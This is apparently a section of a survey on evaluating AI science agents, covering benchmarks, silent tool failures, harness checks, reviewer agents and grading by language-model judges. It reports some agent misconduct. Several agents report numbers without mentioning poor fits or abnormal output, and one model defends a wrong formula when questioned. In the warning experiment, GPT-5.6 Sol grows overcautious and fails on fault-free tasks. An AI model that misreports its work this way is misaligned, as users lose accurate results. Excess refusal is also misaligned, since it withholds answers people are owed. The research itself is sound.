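| Claude Opus 5 | 57.9% | 39% | $6.70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.4% | 6% | $7.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.1% | 20% | $2.79 |

Opus 5 and Astra tie overall, but chemistry makes up 43 of the 146 tasks. If both models attempted every task, Astra averaged about 79% on the other tasks and Opus about 66%. Astra's chemistry score is also a weaker measure of chemistry ability than it seems, because the GPT models often wrote an empty answer file first and ran out of steps before filling it in, which happened in 77 of their chemistry runs.

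Running out of steps was the main problem for the weaker models too. Of the 1,100 runs that fell short of full credit, 667 produced nothing to mark, and 613 of those had run out of steps. Another 400 gave a wrong answer, and 33 produced an invalid file.

Checking the answer did not always help. In one chemistry task, Opus 5 reconstructed a complicated molecule from a drawing and got the atoms and bonds right but the three-dimensional arrangement wrong. It checked the structure by converting its answer into other formats and back, which reproduced the mistake. It needed to compare the result with the original drawing.

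### Screen or command line

In 122 of the 146 tasks, agents could also use a command line, typing instructions instead of finding buttons. Runs that earned full credit used it for a larger share of their steps than other runs on the same task, typically by 11 percentage points. The difference disappears among runs of the same model in the same field, so it does not show that the command line caused the success. Better models use the command line more and also succeed more.

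On the 23 QuPath tasks, Opus 5 used commands or scripts in 84% of its steps and scored 44%, while Claude Sonnet 5 used them in 21% and scored 16%. Testers could separate this difference in habit from a difference in ability by blocking the command line in half of the runs.

Comparing scores across benchmarks can't settle the question either. Opus 5 scored much lower on Terminal-Bench-Science, which uses only the command line, but that benchmark was built to be hard for models of Opus 5's generation.

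### Reading raw results

An agent that can run an instrument still has to interpret its output. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench in November 2026 to test this on 100 routine tasks. OpenAI and the enzyme design company Ligo took the tasks from real experiments. The tasks include photographs of bacterial colonies and of gels, which separate DNA fragments by size. Authors choose the images in scientific papers, so tests built on published figures may leave out the failed and ambiguous results that biologists see every day.

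GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available marks and GPT-5.6 Sol earned 43.8%, both with a high reasoning setting. DeepTech describes two of Astra's mistakes. In one task, Astra correctly distinguished two band patterns on a gel but matched them to the wrong samples, so it picked the wrong colony. In another, it missed some colonies and counted empty spots as colonies. Its total was about 12% too high, which understates the miscounting because the two kinds of error partly cancelled.

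### Choosing the next experiment

In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) test whether an agent can read laboratory records and decide what to do next. Their company, Gamow Labs, built the benchmark, which is unrelated to LABBench2. Its 20 tasks come from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. The agent gets the records that existed when the laboratory had to make a decision, and graders check its answer against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided.

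GPT-6 Astra passed 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 40.5%, both with 95% intervals from about 33% to 49%. Each of the five agents tried each task once. Astra took a median of 5 minutes per task, and Opus took 35 minutes.

The agents passed 47% of the criteria that required them to identify something, such as what a measurement represents, but 21% of those that required them to choose or rank. No agent passed any of the thirteen criteria about which experiment should come first. In one task, a compound that kills cells also quickly switches on a signalling pathway, and nobody knows whether the pathway causes the deaths. Four of the five agents designed the experiment that would answer this question but ranked it second instead of first.

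Reilly and colleagues next selected five decisions that every agent had got wrong and added one sentence to each prompt. For the cell-death task, they told the agent to prioritize the experiment that could distinguish a cause from a bystander. None of the added sentences contained the answer or any new biology. Astra then made all five decisions correctly, and its average score on those tasks rose from about 33% to 64%.

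Astra ran each of these prompts only once, but chance is an unlikely explanation. If it had a 20% chance of getting each decision right on a second try without help, it would get all five right about 3 times in 10,000. The agents had much of the knowledge they needed. Li and Ho found something similar in genetics problems, where models identified warning signs in the data but did not change the analysis.

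Still, deciding what matters was a large part of the test, and the added sentence did that part for the agent. It works much like the method guidance in BixBench3's prompts. A biologist who already knows which principle applies can get good advice from Astra, but one who doesn't may get a confidently worded plan with the experiments in the wrong order. The benchmark also treats the laboratory's decision as correct, although another choice may sometimes have been reasonable. Gamow Labs sells tasks of this kind, so it benefits if they look hard and agents' failures on them look fixable.

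### What a successful demonstration proves

If one sentence can nearly double a score, a demonstration is hard to interpret unless its authors report everything that people told the agent. The same goes for failed runs. An agent that succeeds with probability *p* will succeed at least once in *n* attempts with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

AISLE's agents met the four-ingredient target in Sydney in about 5.6% of runs. At that rate, a team that tried 20 times would have a 68% chance of at least one success to report.

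A few successes without a failure prove little about reliability. If all *n* attempts succeeded, the true success rate could be as low as 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> at the usual 95% confidence level. This lower bound is 5% after one attempt, 37% after three and 74% after ten. It assumes that the attempts are independent and applies only to the same task and equipment.

People's work is easy to leave out because it often happens before or after the part shown in the video. Scientists prepare reagents and write drivers, and graduate students repair robots remotely, as the title *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) suggests. The results are still real, and a system that needs a technician twice a day may be well worth having, but its success rate measures the system and the technician together.

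Claims about a real product can still be wrong. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory for making inorganic materials, became well known for the new materials it reported. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recounts that in January 2026 the A-Lab team published a correction revising its claims about which materials were new and how the syntheses had turned out. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes the risk that an agent runs a correct protocol, gets a sound measurement and attaches an explanation that nothing in the experiment tested. OpenAI's cloning study addressed this risk by running extra experiments without the new proteins. A demonstration that stops at the first success will not include such experiments.

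## Undetected misuse of scientific software

When a simulation crashes or a database returns an error message, the agent can see that something went wrong and try again. But many mistakes with scientific software produce no crash or error message. The program finishes and returns a number that looks reasonable, and the agent reports it. Evaluators may then count the run as a success, or attribute a fault in the tool to the model.

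### Benign, loud and silent errors

Park and colleagues, who built a simulation agent called Paimon, sort errors by how much harm they do and whether anyone would notice. If the user in the earlier molecular dynamics example asked for a time step of 2 femtoseconds, setting it to 1 femtosecond would be a benign error, because it doubles the number of steps but leaves the results valid. The crash at 10 femtoseconds is a loud error. The corrupted run at 3 femtoseconds is a silent error, which only someone who reads the input script will find. Setting the temperature to 3,000 K instead of 300 K is also a loud error, even without a crash, because the results are obviously wrong.

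One of Paimon's tasks was to measure how lithium ions move through a battery liquid. LAMMPS does this by averaging the squared distance the ions have travelled. The agent turned on an option called `com`, apparently to remove any drift of the whole liquid. But this option subtracts the average motion of only the selected atoms, here the lithium ions, so it removes some of the movement being measured. The basic version of the agent made this mistake in 99 of 100 scripts, and LAMMPS accepted all of them. The scripts for a harder task, depositing copper atoms on a surface, all failed too, but mostly because of a badly placed region that causes an obvious error. The two pass rates, 1% and 0%, are almost the same, but a scientist would notice only the second kind of failure.

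Park and colleagues also had the improved system run the whole lithium study 30 times. Twenty-two runs had no errors, four had benign errors and four had silent errors. A single agent with the same tools and instructions had 12 silent errors and one loud error in 30 runs. If the two were equally prone to silent errors, a gap this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time, but Park and colleagues caution that they did not look for the best possible single agent.

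Whether an error is silent also depends on what the agent tells the user. Paimon's instructions are to extend the simulation if a straight line fits the lithium data poorly. In four runs, the fit fell just short of the requirement and the agent reported a result anyway. Park and colleagues classified the error as benign in the three runs where the report mentioned the poor fit, and as silent in the fourth, where it didn't.

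### From the database to the answer

The same thing happens with databases. Singh and colleagues define a silent failure in this setting as a tool call that appears to succeed but returns incomplete or altered information without adequate notice to the agent or user.

One example is a truncated list, like the 20-record NCBI lists described earlier. EMDB, an archive of molecular structures from electron microscopy, has more than 61,000 entries, but a search through the ToolUniverse platform returns at most 1,000. The agent may report these as all the matches.

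Singh and colleagues audited 15 biological databases and resources on ToolUniverse. They ran 198 test cases, checked the outcomes by hand and confirmed 91 failures. Of these, 52 came from the API, 25 from the wrapper, and 11 from the data source or the agent's interpretation. The auditors could not determine the cause of the remaining three.

The audit found examples at every point in the chain. ChIP-Atlas, a database of proteins that bind to DNA, files a chemically modified form of the protein SMAD3 under plain SMAD3, so the distinction is lost before anyone queries the database. The API of Expression Atlas returns gene activity values without their units. ClinVar collects laboratories' reports on whether genetic variants cause disease. Its website and API both mark which reports count towards the overall verdict, but the ToolUniverse wrapper drops this mark. In another case, the agent received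 all the information it needed but misread a ChIP-Atlas score of 500 as a raw count. The score is −10 log<sub>10</sub>(*q*), where *q* measures how likely the result is to be a false alarm, so 500 means a *q* of 10<sup>−50</sup>.

The agent usually told the user about loud failures, such as an unavailable service, but often said nothing about truncated results.

Singh and colleagues had an AI agent search documentation, release notes and bug reports for likely problems, and then wrote queries to trigger them. The 91 failures in 198 cases are therefore examples of what can go wrong, not an estimate of how often ordinary queries fail. Some of the 91 are closer to missing features, such as an analysis that ChIP-Atlas offers only on its website. The split between API and wrapper is also rough, because the audit describes the EMDB limit as the API's in one place and lists it under the wrapper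 in another.

A second survey found similar problems outside ToolUniverse. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, sent plausible mistakes to 15 public research APIs. Eleven returned a normal-looking but wrong or incomplete result for at least one mistake. Ten ignored a misnamed filter and returned the count for the whole collection, which was up to 691 times too large. NCBI, for instance, requires `human[orgn]` in the search text and ignores a separate setting such as `organism=human`. This survey was also designed to find failures, so it shows how the APIs respond to a mistake but not how often agents make one.

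### Warning signs in the output

Sometimes the output does contain a sign of trouble, but the agent carries on. One of the workflows in CompMat-Bench, the materials science test described earlier, concerns magnetism in chromium nitride (CrN). After a DFT calculation, the agent has to rewrite the electrons' states as Wannier functions, each concentrated in a small region, usually around an atom, and then use them to calculate how strongly the magnetism of neighbouring atoms is linked. The program prints the functions' spread, a measure of how far they extend.

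Zhang and colleagues found spreads of 25 to 28 square ångströms in the runs that passed. Nine of the 15 failed runs used unsuitable settings at this step, and either their spreads reached 105 to 215 square ångströms or part of the procedure did not converge. The magnetic links calculated from these functions were wrong by up to 116%. In all nine runs, the program printed the abnormal result, but the agent went on to the next calculation without correcting the settings.

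A specialist reading the output would have noticed these errors, so they are not silent in Park and colleagues' strict sense. But the reader has to know that a spread of about 26 is normal to recognize 150 as a warning. Zhang and colleagues suspect that researchers learn such things through practice and rarely write them down, so they seldom appear in models' training data. They did not test this, but one way would be to repeat the runs with the normal range stated in the prompt. If the agents then fixed their settings, they had lacked that fact, but if they still carried on, they were not checking their output, much like the agents that never opened PHREEQC's main report.

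In *Plausible but Wrong*, Rawat and Flek (2026) measured how often an agent finishes a calculation but gets it wrong. They tested CMBAgent, an astrophysics agent, on 14 calculations with CAMB, a program that predicts patterns in the radiation left over from the Big Bang. They ran each calculation ten times in each of three conditions, for a total of 420 trials: CMBAgent with CAMB's documentation, CMBAgent without it, and a single reply from GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model.

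Without the documentation, CMBAgent produced a complete output file in 62% of trials, but its average numerical accuracy was only 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. In about 47% of all trials, or about three quarters of those that finished, its settings were mostly correct but its numbers were wrong. With the documentation, 96% of trials finished and the average overall score rose from 0.15 to 0.85. CMBAgent still did badly on two tasks. In one, most trials left out the setting `raw_cl=True`, and this omission changed the result by a factor of about 100,000.

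Rawat and Flek also gave the agent four research problems, with five attempts at each. One problem was to estimate the mass of the dark matter around a galaxy. The agent's highest estimate was nearly 800 times its lowest. Three of the five estimates came with physically implausible values for how concentrated the dark matter is, and the agent didn't point this out in any of its reports.

Their criticism of the agent's work on another problem is less fair. The agent had to fit supernova data, and they fault it for treating the expansion rate of the universe as an unknown to be estimated, although their own prompt told it to do so. These data alone cannot determine the expansion rate, because changing the rate has the same effect on the data as changing the supernovae's true brightness. The agent should have said this, but it did the fit it was asked to do.

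### Evidence that agents collect and ignore

A correct final answer can also come from a poor process. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara et al., 2026) examined this with more than 25,000 runs in eight scientific fields. The runs used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, each in two versions of the agent loop. Some tasks followed a set procedure, such as running a standard simulation. In others, the agent had to form and test hypotheses, for instance by adding chemicals to a simulated solution to identify the metals in it.

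For a sample of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in the agent's written record as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments, changes of belief or final commitments, and marked how they connected. Ríos-García and colleagues then searched these labels for good and bad patterns. In 68% of the records, the agent collected evidence that it did not use. In 53%, it made a claim that it never tested. Only 26% of the records showed the agent revising a belief because of a contradicting result.

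The labels seem reliable, since they agreed with human experts on 95.7% of judgments in a sample of 25 records. The 68% is harder to interpret. Unused evidence was most common in the set-procedure tasks, at 82%, where agents also did best. An agent following a standard procedure may not need every intermediate result. The 60% rate on hypothesis tasks is more worrying, because the evidence should decide the answer in those tasks. A written record may also omit evidence that the model considered. All three models are now old, and nobody has published the same analysis of the leading models at the end of 2026.

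Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that changing the harness cannot repair these failures. In their statistical model, reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the choice between two loops accounted for only 1.5%. But the two loops had the same tools and differed mainly in how the model wrote its requests. A harness can do much more, such as checking tool results and withholding any that fail, which neither loop did.

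### Warnings and withheld values

Dip and colleagues built a harness called SilentGuard and tested it on questions about a catalogue of 400 records, such as how many records meet two conditions. The server had deliberate faults, such as ignoring one of the conditions, but always returned a normal-looking number.

The main check uses simple arithmetic. If *N* is the count the server returns, then for any conditions A and B,

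*N*(A and B) + *N*(A and not B) = *N*(A)

Suppose 90 records meet condition A and 30 of those also meet B. A working server returns 30 records for "A and B" and 60 for "A and not B", which add up to 90. A server that ignores the second condition returns 90 for each query, and the total of 180 reveals the fault. The harness sends the extra queries, so detecting the fault doesn't depend on the model.

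Dip and colleagues then compared ways of responding to a failed check. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers when the server was faulty.

| | Seven open models (average) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0 | 89.4 | 62.3 | 59.0 |
| Warning | 70.1 | 11.3 | 53.9 | 63.2 |
| Warning, and the agent may decline to answer | 18.2 | 2.3 | 35.9 | 45.1 |
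| Suspect value withheld | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

A warning alone hardly helped the open models. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43, and 40% of their wrong answers mentioned the warning, but they still reported the number. GPT-5.6 Sol did act on warnings, but it also became too cautious, and its accuracy on fault-free tasks fell from 98.6% to 77.8%. Withholding the value worked for every model and did not lower accuracy on fault-free tasks for the open models or Sol.

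In exchange, the user often gets no answer. With a faulty server, the open models' correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, because the agent nearly always replied that it could not determine the count. If a quarter of tasks had such faults, the agent would answer 67% of all tasks instead of 90%, but the share of its answers that were wrong would fall from 24.6% to 3.3%. This is usually better for research, because a scientist can look up a missing count elsewhere but has no reason to recheck a wrong one.

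The 1.7% applies only to the kinds of fault the check was designed to catch. Dip and colleagues later wrote six new kinds and ran the harness on them without a model. Wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%, and correct answers fell by half. If a search also matches related forms of a word, for example, all its counts are wrong in a consistent way and still add up. They also tried having the harness repair suspect counts by calculating them another way. On the new faults, this produced 49 wrong counts that the harness marked as verified, which is worse than giving no answer.

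### Checking agents

Many developers add a second model to review the first one's work. Dip and colleagues tested when this helps. In some runs the reviewer saw only the agent's work, and in others it also saw the results of the extra queries. Its verdict was either advice to the agent or an order that the harness enforced. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers from the seven open models.

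| | Reviewer advises | Reviewer can block |
|---|---|---|
| Without the extra queries | 71.7 | 70.8 |
| With the extra queries | 71.2 | 6.1 |

A reviewer therefore needs both independent evidence and the power to stop a result. Paimon's reviewer compared the agent's script with the software's documentation and could send the script back. When the agent calculated heat flow, it often left out a necessary option called `virial`. The reviewer raised the share of correct scripts from 72% to 95%. In the lithium study, some runs reached the last stage and reported a wrong value within a factor of two of the right one. Adding the reviewer reduced the share of such runs from 17.8% to 7.5%.

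Asking an agent to check its own work can make things worse. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) describes a project in which a researcher with no training in fluid mechanics used GPT and Claude to simulate graphene growing on copper. In one version, graphene covered nearly all the copper in half a second, about 200 times too fast, because Claude had written a formula for gas density upside down. The researcher questioned the result three times, and each time Claude defended it with plausible physics. The researcher found the fault only by checking the code by hand. GPT set the speed of the incoming gas about four times too high, and the mistake went uncorrected through 13 further prompts. A check on the flow had missed the error because it covered the flow's pattern but not its speed.

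A test with a known answer did help. If the chemical reactions are switched off, the amount of methane should hardly change along the tube. In one faulty version it dropped to 27% of its starting value, which even a beginner could see was wrong. This was a single project, so it can't show how common such errors are.

Yang (2026), in *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation*, claims that a checking agent cut silent failures, meaning wrong answers given with no warning, from 42% to 1.5% of 134 cases. Before any code runs, the agent checks that the units agree, that the equations have a single stable solution and that the numerical method will approach it. After the run, it checks the result against physical laws such as conservation of mass. The first set of checks reduced the number of silent failures from 56 to 8, and the second reduced it to 2.

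However, Yang used 12 of the 134 cases to design the checks, and another 50 were inputs written to probe the system's weak points. The best evidence comes from the other 72, which 12 outside scientists took from their own research. An independent coordinator collected them, and Yang fixed the rules for judging success before the first run. The system solved 89% of these tasks with the checking agent and 53% without it. With the agent, it rejected five tasks, ran out of memory on two and got one wrong. One wrong answer in 72 is 1.4%, but with so few tasks the true rate could be as high as 7.5%.

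The checks probably help a great deal, although some of the gain may come from extra attempts, since the agent can send a plan back up to three times. There is less reason to expect the 1.5% rate elsewhere. Yang is the only author and works for the company developing the system, a conflict of interest that the paper acknowledges. The paper also reports in one place that the checking agent caught all four problems set up with the wrong equations, and in another that it catches 75% of such problems. SilentGuard's results on new faults also show that a check can do very well on the errors its designers had in mind and much less well on others.

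### Effects on test scores

A test that counts finished runs as successes will overstate an agent's ability. By that measure, CMBAgent without documentation would have scored 62% on Rawat and Flek's calculations instead of its actual 15%.

Checking the answers solves that problem, but a model can then lose marks for someone else's mistake. Dip and colleagues asked agents to count records in nine real databases. With correct documentation, the seven open models got 92.1% of the counts right on average. When the researchers changed one filter name in the documentation, the same models got 3.5% right. A tester who didn't know about the change would conclude that these models can't query a database. A careful user might have noticed that the filter had no effect, so the models were partly at fault. But they got 70.8% right when the harness rejected the unknown filter name instead of letting the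 database ignore it, so they could mostly fix the mistake once they got an error message. The incomplete example in the LAMMPS manual misled at least three models in CompMat-Bench, and this also counted against them.

The opposite can happen if testers prepare the answer key with the same faulty wrapper. An agent that reports the shortened list then gets full marks, and a better agent that notices the limit and fetches the rest is marked wrong.

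Testers can estimate how much of a low score is due to the tools. Before the test, they can compare a sample of the wrapper's output with the database's own website. Afterwards, they can rerun the failed questions with the correct tool output pasted into the prompt. If the model then answers correctly, the original failure came from the tool or from how the model used it, and the record of the original run should show which.

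They also need to count refusals separately from wrong answers. When the server is faulty, agents score lower on accuracy with SilentGuard, even though it prevents most of their wrong answers.

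## Grading by experts, fixed rules and language models

A program can mark a calculated pH by comparing two numbers. A plan for making a drug is much harder to mark, and two graders can reach opposite verdicts on the same answers, as happened with ChemCrow, the chemistry agent described earlier.

### Chemists and GPT-4 grade ChemCrow

Bran and colleagues gave 14 tasks to ChemCrow and to GPT-4 without tools. Four expert chemists graded every answer for correct chemistry, quality of reasoning and completeness, which gave 56 ratings of each system. To hide which system wrote each answer, the researchers shuffled the order and had a model rewrite ChemCrow's output in an ordinary chatbot style. A separate copy of GPT-4 also graded each task once, acting as a teacher with two students.

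The chemists strongly preferred ChemCrow, but the GPT-4 judge preferred plain GPT-4. The chemists rated the two systems' reasoning about equally, as expected, since GPT-4 does the reasoning in both. They rated ChemCrow higher on the chemistry and on how fully it completed the task. GPT-4 did better only on easy tasks, such as making paracetamol, where it could probably recall a published route.

*ChemCrow* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, used 12 tasks and gives average scores out of 10. The authors marked the answers themselves.

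| | GPT-4 | ChemCrow |
|---|---|---|
| Correct chemistry (human graders) | 4.79 | 9.25 |
| Completeness (human graders) | 6.87 | 9.62 |
| GPT-4 judge | about equal | about equal |

One task was to make Takemoto's catalyst. ChemCrow proposed joining two molecules in a single step, and IBM's robotic laboratory made the catalyst that way. GPT-4 proposed a six-step route that did not lead to the catalyst and used unnecessary protecting groups, which are temporary caps on the reactive parts of a molecule. Bran and colleagues report that the judge still gave GPT-4 the higher grade and said its answer "demonstrates a deep understanding of organic synthesis".

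The GPT-4 judge received only text. To find the error, it would have had to work out the structure behind each chemical name and check that each reaction led to the next. It probably couldn't work out the structures, since the newer GPT-4o converted none of 50 names correctly without tools in the ChemToolAgent tests. It could still recognise an orderly answer that used the right terms. The chemists received drawings of the molecules, which the researchers had made with a name-conversion program that the judge did not have.

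The instructions also differed, in that the researchers told the judge to grade only whether the answer addressed the task and whether the thought process was correct. They never directly asked it to check the facts. The judge did better when a task's requirements were visible in the text. One task required the exact starting materials for a cholesterol drug and their prices. GPT-4 provided neither, and the judge gave it a 6 and ChemCrow a 9.

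### Programs that test the answer

Good writing doesn't affect a fixed-rule grader's scores, because the grader doesn't assess prose. But the grader has to accept every correct answer, and some tasks, such as primer design, have many.

The polymerase chain reaction (PCR) copies the stretch of DNA between two primers. If a gene occupies positions 1,001 to 1,900 of a longer sequence, one pair of primers might copy positions 950 to 1,960 and another 930 to 1,940. Both copies contain the whole gene, so both pairs are correct.

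Laurent and colleagues wrote a checking program, which they call a verifier function, for each type of sequence task in LABBench2. The one for primers simulates the PCR. In outline, such a program finds where each primer matches the DNA, works out which stretch the reaction would copy and checks that it is the requested one. The cloning verifiers check each DNA piece and enzyme as well as the finished product.

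A verifier can test only what its programmers included. For example, primers sometimes stick to each other instead of to the gene, and a simulation that leaves this out will pass a design that fails in the laboratory.

The materials science test CompMat-Bench has 1,191 checks for its 94 tasks. Zhang and colleagues sort them into four kinds:

| Kind of check | What it accepts | Example |
|---|---|---|
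| Range | Any value in an interval | An energy within 10% of 6.1272 meV, so from about 5.51 to 6.74 |
| Subset | Any choice for settings that don't affect the study's claim | The grader checks the magnetism setting only for magnetic materials |
| Physical equivalence | Any description of the same physical thing | A crystal whose atoms have all shifted together |
| Exact match | One value | A whole number, a sign, or a yes-or-no answer |

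The reference values come from the researchers' own reproduction of each study, because papers often omit inputs that affect the result. The grader also gives credit for a setting that an agent left at the software's default, if that default is acceptable.

An answer passes a task only if it passes every check, so small faults in the rules can add up. Tasks have a median of 12 checks and a maximum of 55. If each check had an independent 1% chance of rejecting a sound answer, a task with 12 checks would reject 11% of sound answers (1 − 0.99<sup>12</sup>) and one with 55 checks would reject 42%. To catch such problems, a materials researcher with a PhD reviewed each task and considered whether an essentially correct answer could fail.

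*HEPTABench* (2026), a framework for tests in particle physics, can give partial credit for a value that falls just outside the tolerance. Its checks can accept algebraically equivalent formulas, so 2(*x* + 1) and 2*x* + 2 count as the same answer. Some tasks have a validity gate, which gives no credit for the results unless the agent first meets a basic requirement. The framework saves the compared values with each verdict, so a scientist who suspects that a rule is unfair can check it.

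### A pass mark based on expert ratings

BixBench3 gives each file a similarity score between 0 and 1. To set the pass mark, Koch and colleagues asked experts to rate 25 agent-made files from 1 to 5. A rating of 4 or more meant that any differences from the published file did not change its main biological interpretation. The files rated 4 or more had an average similarity score of 0.80, so they made that the pass mark.

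This ties the pass mark to scientific meaning, but the average is an odd choice of cutoff. Unless all the acceptable files had the same score, some fell below the average. Five acceptable files with scores of 0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.75 and 0.50 would average 0.80, and two of them would fail. It would be better to choose the cutoff that best separates acceptable files from unacceptable ones and report how many of each it misclassifies. Twenty-five ratings are also too few to support a rule that decided 1,794 verdicts in the benchmark's first results.

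Expert ratings of similarity to the published file can't correct a mistake in that file. An agent that avoided the original authors' error could lose marks for doing so, as agents did with the faulty answer key in the PHREEQC test.

### Rubrics marked by a language model

Fixed rules don't work well for grading an answer such as "repeat the experiment with a different control, because the current one cannot rule out contamination". For answers like this, testers often write a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet, and use a language model to judge which criteria the answer meets.

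OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) describes a set of 750 biology and medicine tasks written by scientists with PhD-level training and industry experience. Its rubrics contain 19,020 criteria, about 25 per task. Each criterion covers one expected claim, calculation, decision or justification. The judge's job is much easier than in ChemCrow, because an expert has already worked out what a correct answer should contain. If the rubric requires the route to begin with a certain molecule, the judge only has to check that it does.

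*BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) has 149 tasks on adapting published laboratory protocols, and GPT-5.6 Terra grades each criterion in a separate request. This should make a well-written answer less likely to earn marks for criteria it doesn't meet.

*K-Bench* (2026), a set of tasks from real users of scientific agents, has its judge inspect the agent's output files and base every score on evidence. Under its instructions, the judge must treat a script that was never run as having produced no results, avoid clustering its scores around 6 or 7, and save 9 and 10 for work of publishable quality. The absolute scores therefore depend partly on how strict the testers asked the judge to be.

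A rubric limits the judge to problems its writers expected. *BIABench* (2026), which tests agents on analyzing microscope images, scores the final result and uses a rubric to score the process. When an expert applied the process rubric to 20 runs, the five runs with result scores below 0.1 received process scores between 0.74 and 0.82. Replacing the judge with an expert did not solve this problem, because work that ended in a wrong result could still score highly on the rubric.

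### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Testers usually check a judge by having experts mark some of the same answers. Raw agreement is the share of items on which two graders give the same verdict. It can be high just because most items pass. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement *p*<sub>o</sub> with the agreement *p*<sub>e</sub> that would occur by chance if each grader kept the same pass rate but assigned verdicts at random:

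κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

The most serious criteria in *BIABench* show why the correction matters. The expert and the judge both marked 221 of these critical items, and they agreed on 97%. The expert failed only eight, of which the judge caught four. The published figures imply that the judge also failed three items that the expert passed:

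| | Judge passed | Judge failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert passed | 210 | 3 | 213 |
| Expert failed | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 214 | 7 | 221 |

Raw agreement is (210 + 4)/221, or 96.8%. Chance agreement is (213 × 214 + 8 × 7)/221<sup>2</sup>, or 93.4%. Kappa is therefore (0.968 − 0.934)/(1 − 0.934), or about 0.52. A judge that passed every item without reading it would agree with the expert 96.4% of the time and have a kappa of 0.

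The judge missed four of the eight critical failures, the mistakes a scientist would most want it to find. With so few cases, the true share it misses could be anywhere from about 16% to 84%.

*ResearchRubrics* (2025), a test of agents that write research reports, uses macro F1 for the same purpose. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each possible verdict, so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one. For the table above, the F1 score is 0.98 for passes and 0.53 for failures, which gives a macro F1 of 0.76.

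### Judges compared with experts

Across all the criteria in *BIABench*, the expert and the judge both graded 922 items and agreed on 87% of them (a kappa of about 0.67). The judge passed 27% of the items that the expert failed, and failed 7% of those that the expert passed. Its main weakness was therefore leniency towards bad work, as with ChemCrow's judge, even though *BIABench*'s judge was a much newer model with a rubric. The overall pass rates, 73% for the expert and 75% for the judge, don't show this leniency because many of the judge's errors cancelled out.

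*Into the Unknown* (2026), a test on open research problems, found that the judge's agreement with experts depends on what the judge has to decide. The judge matched the experts in all 41 cases when deciding whether a submission had done what its assigned research direction asked. The true agreement rate could still be as low as 93%, by the formula given in the laboratory section for unbroken successes.

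The judge did worse when experts read the submissions as a journal reviewer would. The rubrics covered 94% of the major weaknesses the experts raised, and the judge's assessment matched theirs on 83% of those, or about 78% of all the major weaknesses. The rubrics missed the most in the papers the experts criticised most. One expert complained that a paper did not tell a story or guide the reader through its findings, which is difficult to turn into a checklist item.

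A judge may also rate the same work differently each time it marks it. When *Into the Unknown* had two judges each mark the same work four times, one gave the same rating every time on 90% of the research criteria and the other on 95%.

Two language models can give very different scores to the same work. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), which graded research plans, Gemini 2.5 Pro often gave scores 1.5 to 2 times as high as Claude Sonnet 4 did. If one judge passes 60% of the items and another passes 30%, they must disagree on at least 30% of them. GPT-5 still ranked first with all three judges, one of which was GPT-5 itself. A ranking can therefore stay the same when the judge changes, even though scores from different judges are not comparable.

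*BenchBench-Protocol* found no significant difference between the scores from two grader models. This suggests that the grading is consistent, but it does not show that either model graded correctly. Two models trained on much the same text may have learned the same false statement about an enzyme, and if the agent has learned it too, both will mark its answer as correct.

Independent evidence is the best protection against such shared errors, as in the experiments with faulty databases. A reference answer gives a judge some of this evidence but may not be enough. The AutoMat judge had a procedure written by experts but still passed the agent that had picked its temperature range to match the claim.

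### How far experts agree

A judge can't be expected to match experts more closely than the experts match each other. Suppose that each expert gives the right verdict with probability *q*, and that their mistakes are independent. Two experts then agree with probability

*A* = *q*<sup>2</sup> + (1 − *q*)<sup>2</sup>

If two experts agree on 90% of the items, *q* is about 0.95, so a perfect judge would match either expert about 95% of the time. If they agree on 80%, a perfect judge would match either one about 89% of the time. *BIABench*'s 87% could be close to the limit or well short of it, depending on how often a second expert would have agreed with the first.

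For LifeSciBench, OpenAI accepted a task only if it had a verifiable answer or if at least 90% of the reviewers in the field agreed. Every accepted task went through at least two rounds of expert review. The 90% figure describes the experts' agreement about the tasks, not how well a model marks the answers. The rule also removes questions that divide specialists, which makes the grading fairer but means that experts will probably agree more on the benchmark than on everyday research decisions, where they often differ.

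### How grading errors change a tool gain

Grading errors matter particularly when testers compare scores with and without tools. Let *s* be the true share of correct answers, *m* the share of wrong answers that the grader passes and *r* the share of right answers that it fails. The measured score is then

*s*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *s*)*m*

If *m* and *r* are the same in both conditions, the measured tool gain is the true gain multiplied by 1 − *r* − *m*. *BIABench*'s judge had an *r* of 0.07 and an *m* of 0.27, so at those rates a true gain of 30 points would be measured as about 20.

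ChemCrow's results suggest that a judge's error rates can also differ between conditions. Suppose a model answers 20% of the tasks correctly without tools, and its wrong answers are so fluent that the judge passes 80% of them. With tools, it answers 70% correctly, and the judge passes only 27% of its wrong answers. If the judge fails 7% of right answers in both conditions, the measured scores are 82.6% without tools and 73.2% with them, so a true gain of 50 points would look like a loss of about 9.

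Fixed rules usually have the opposite weakness. Few wrong answers pass a strict numerical check, but *r* can be large if several methods are valid. BixBench3's method guidance is meant to prevent this. CompMat-Bench can remove some of its guidance because many of its checks test physical results that don't depend on one exact procedure.

### Choosing a grader

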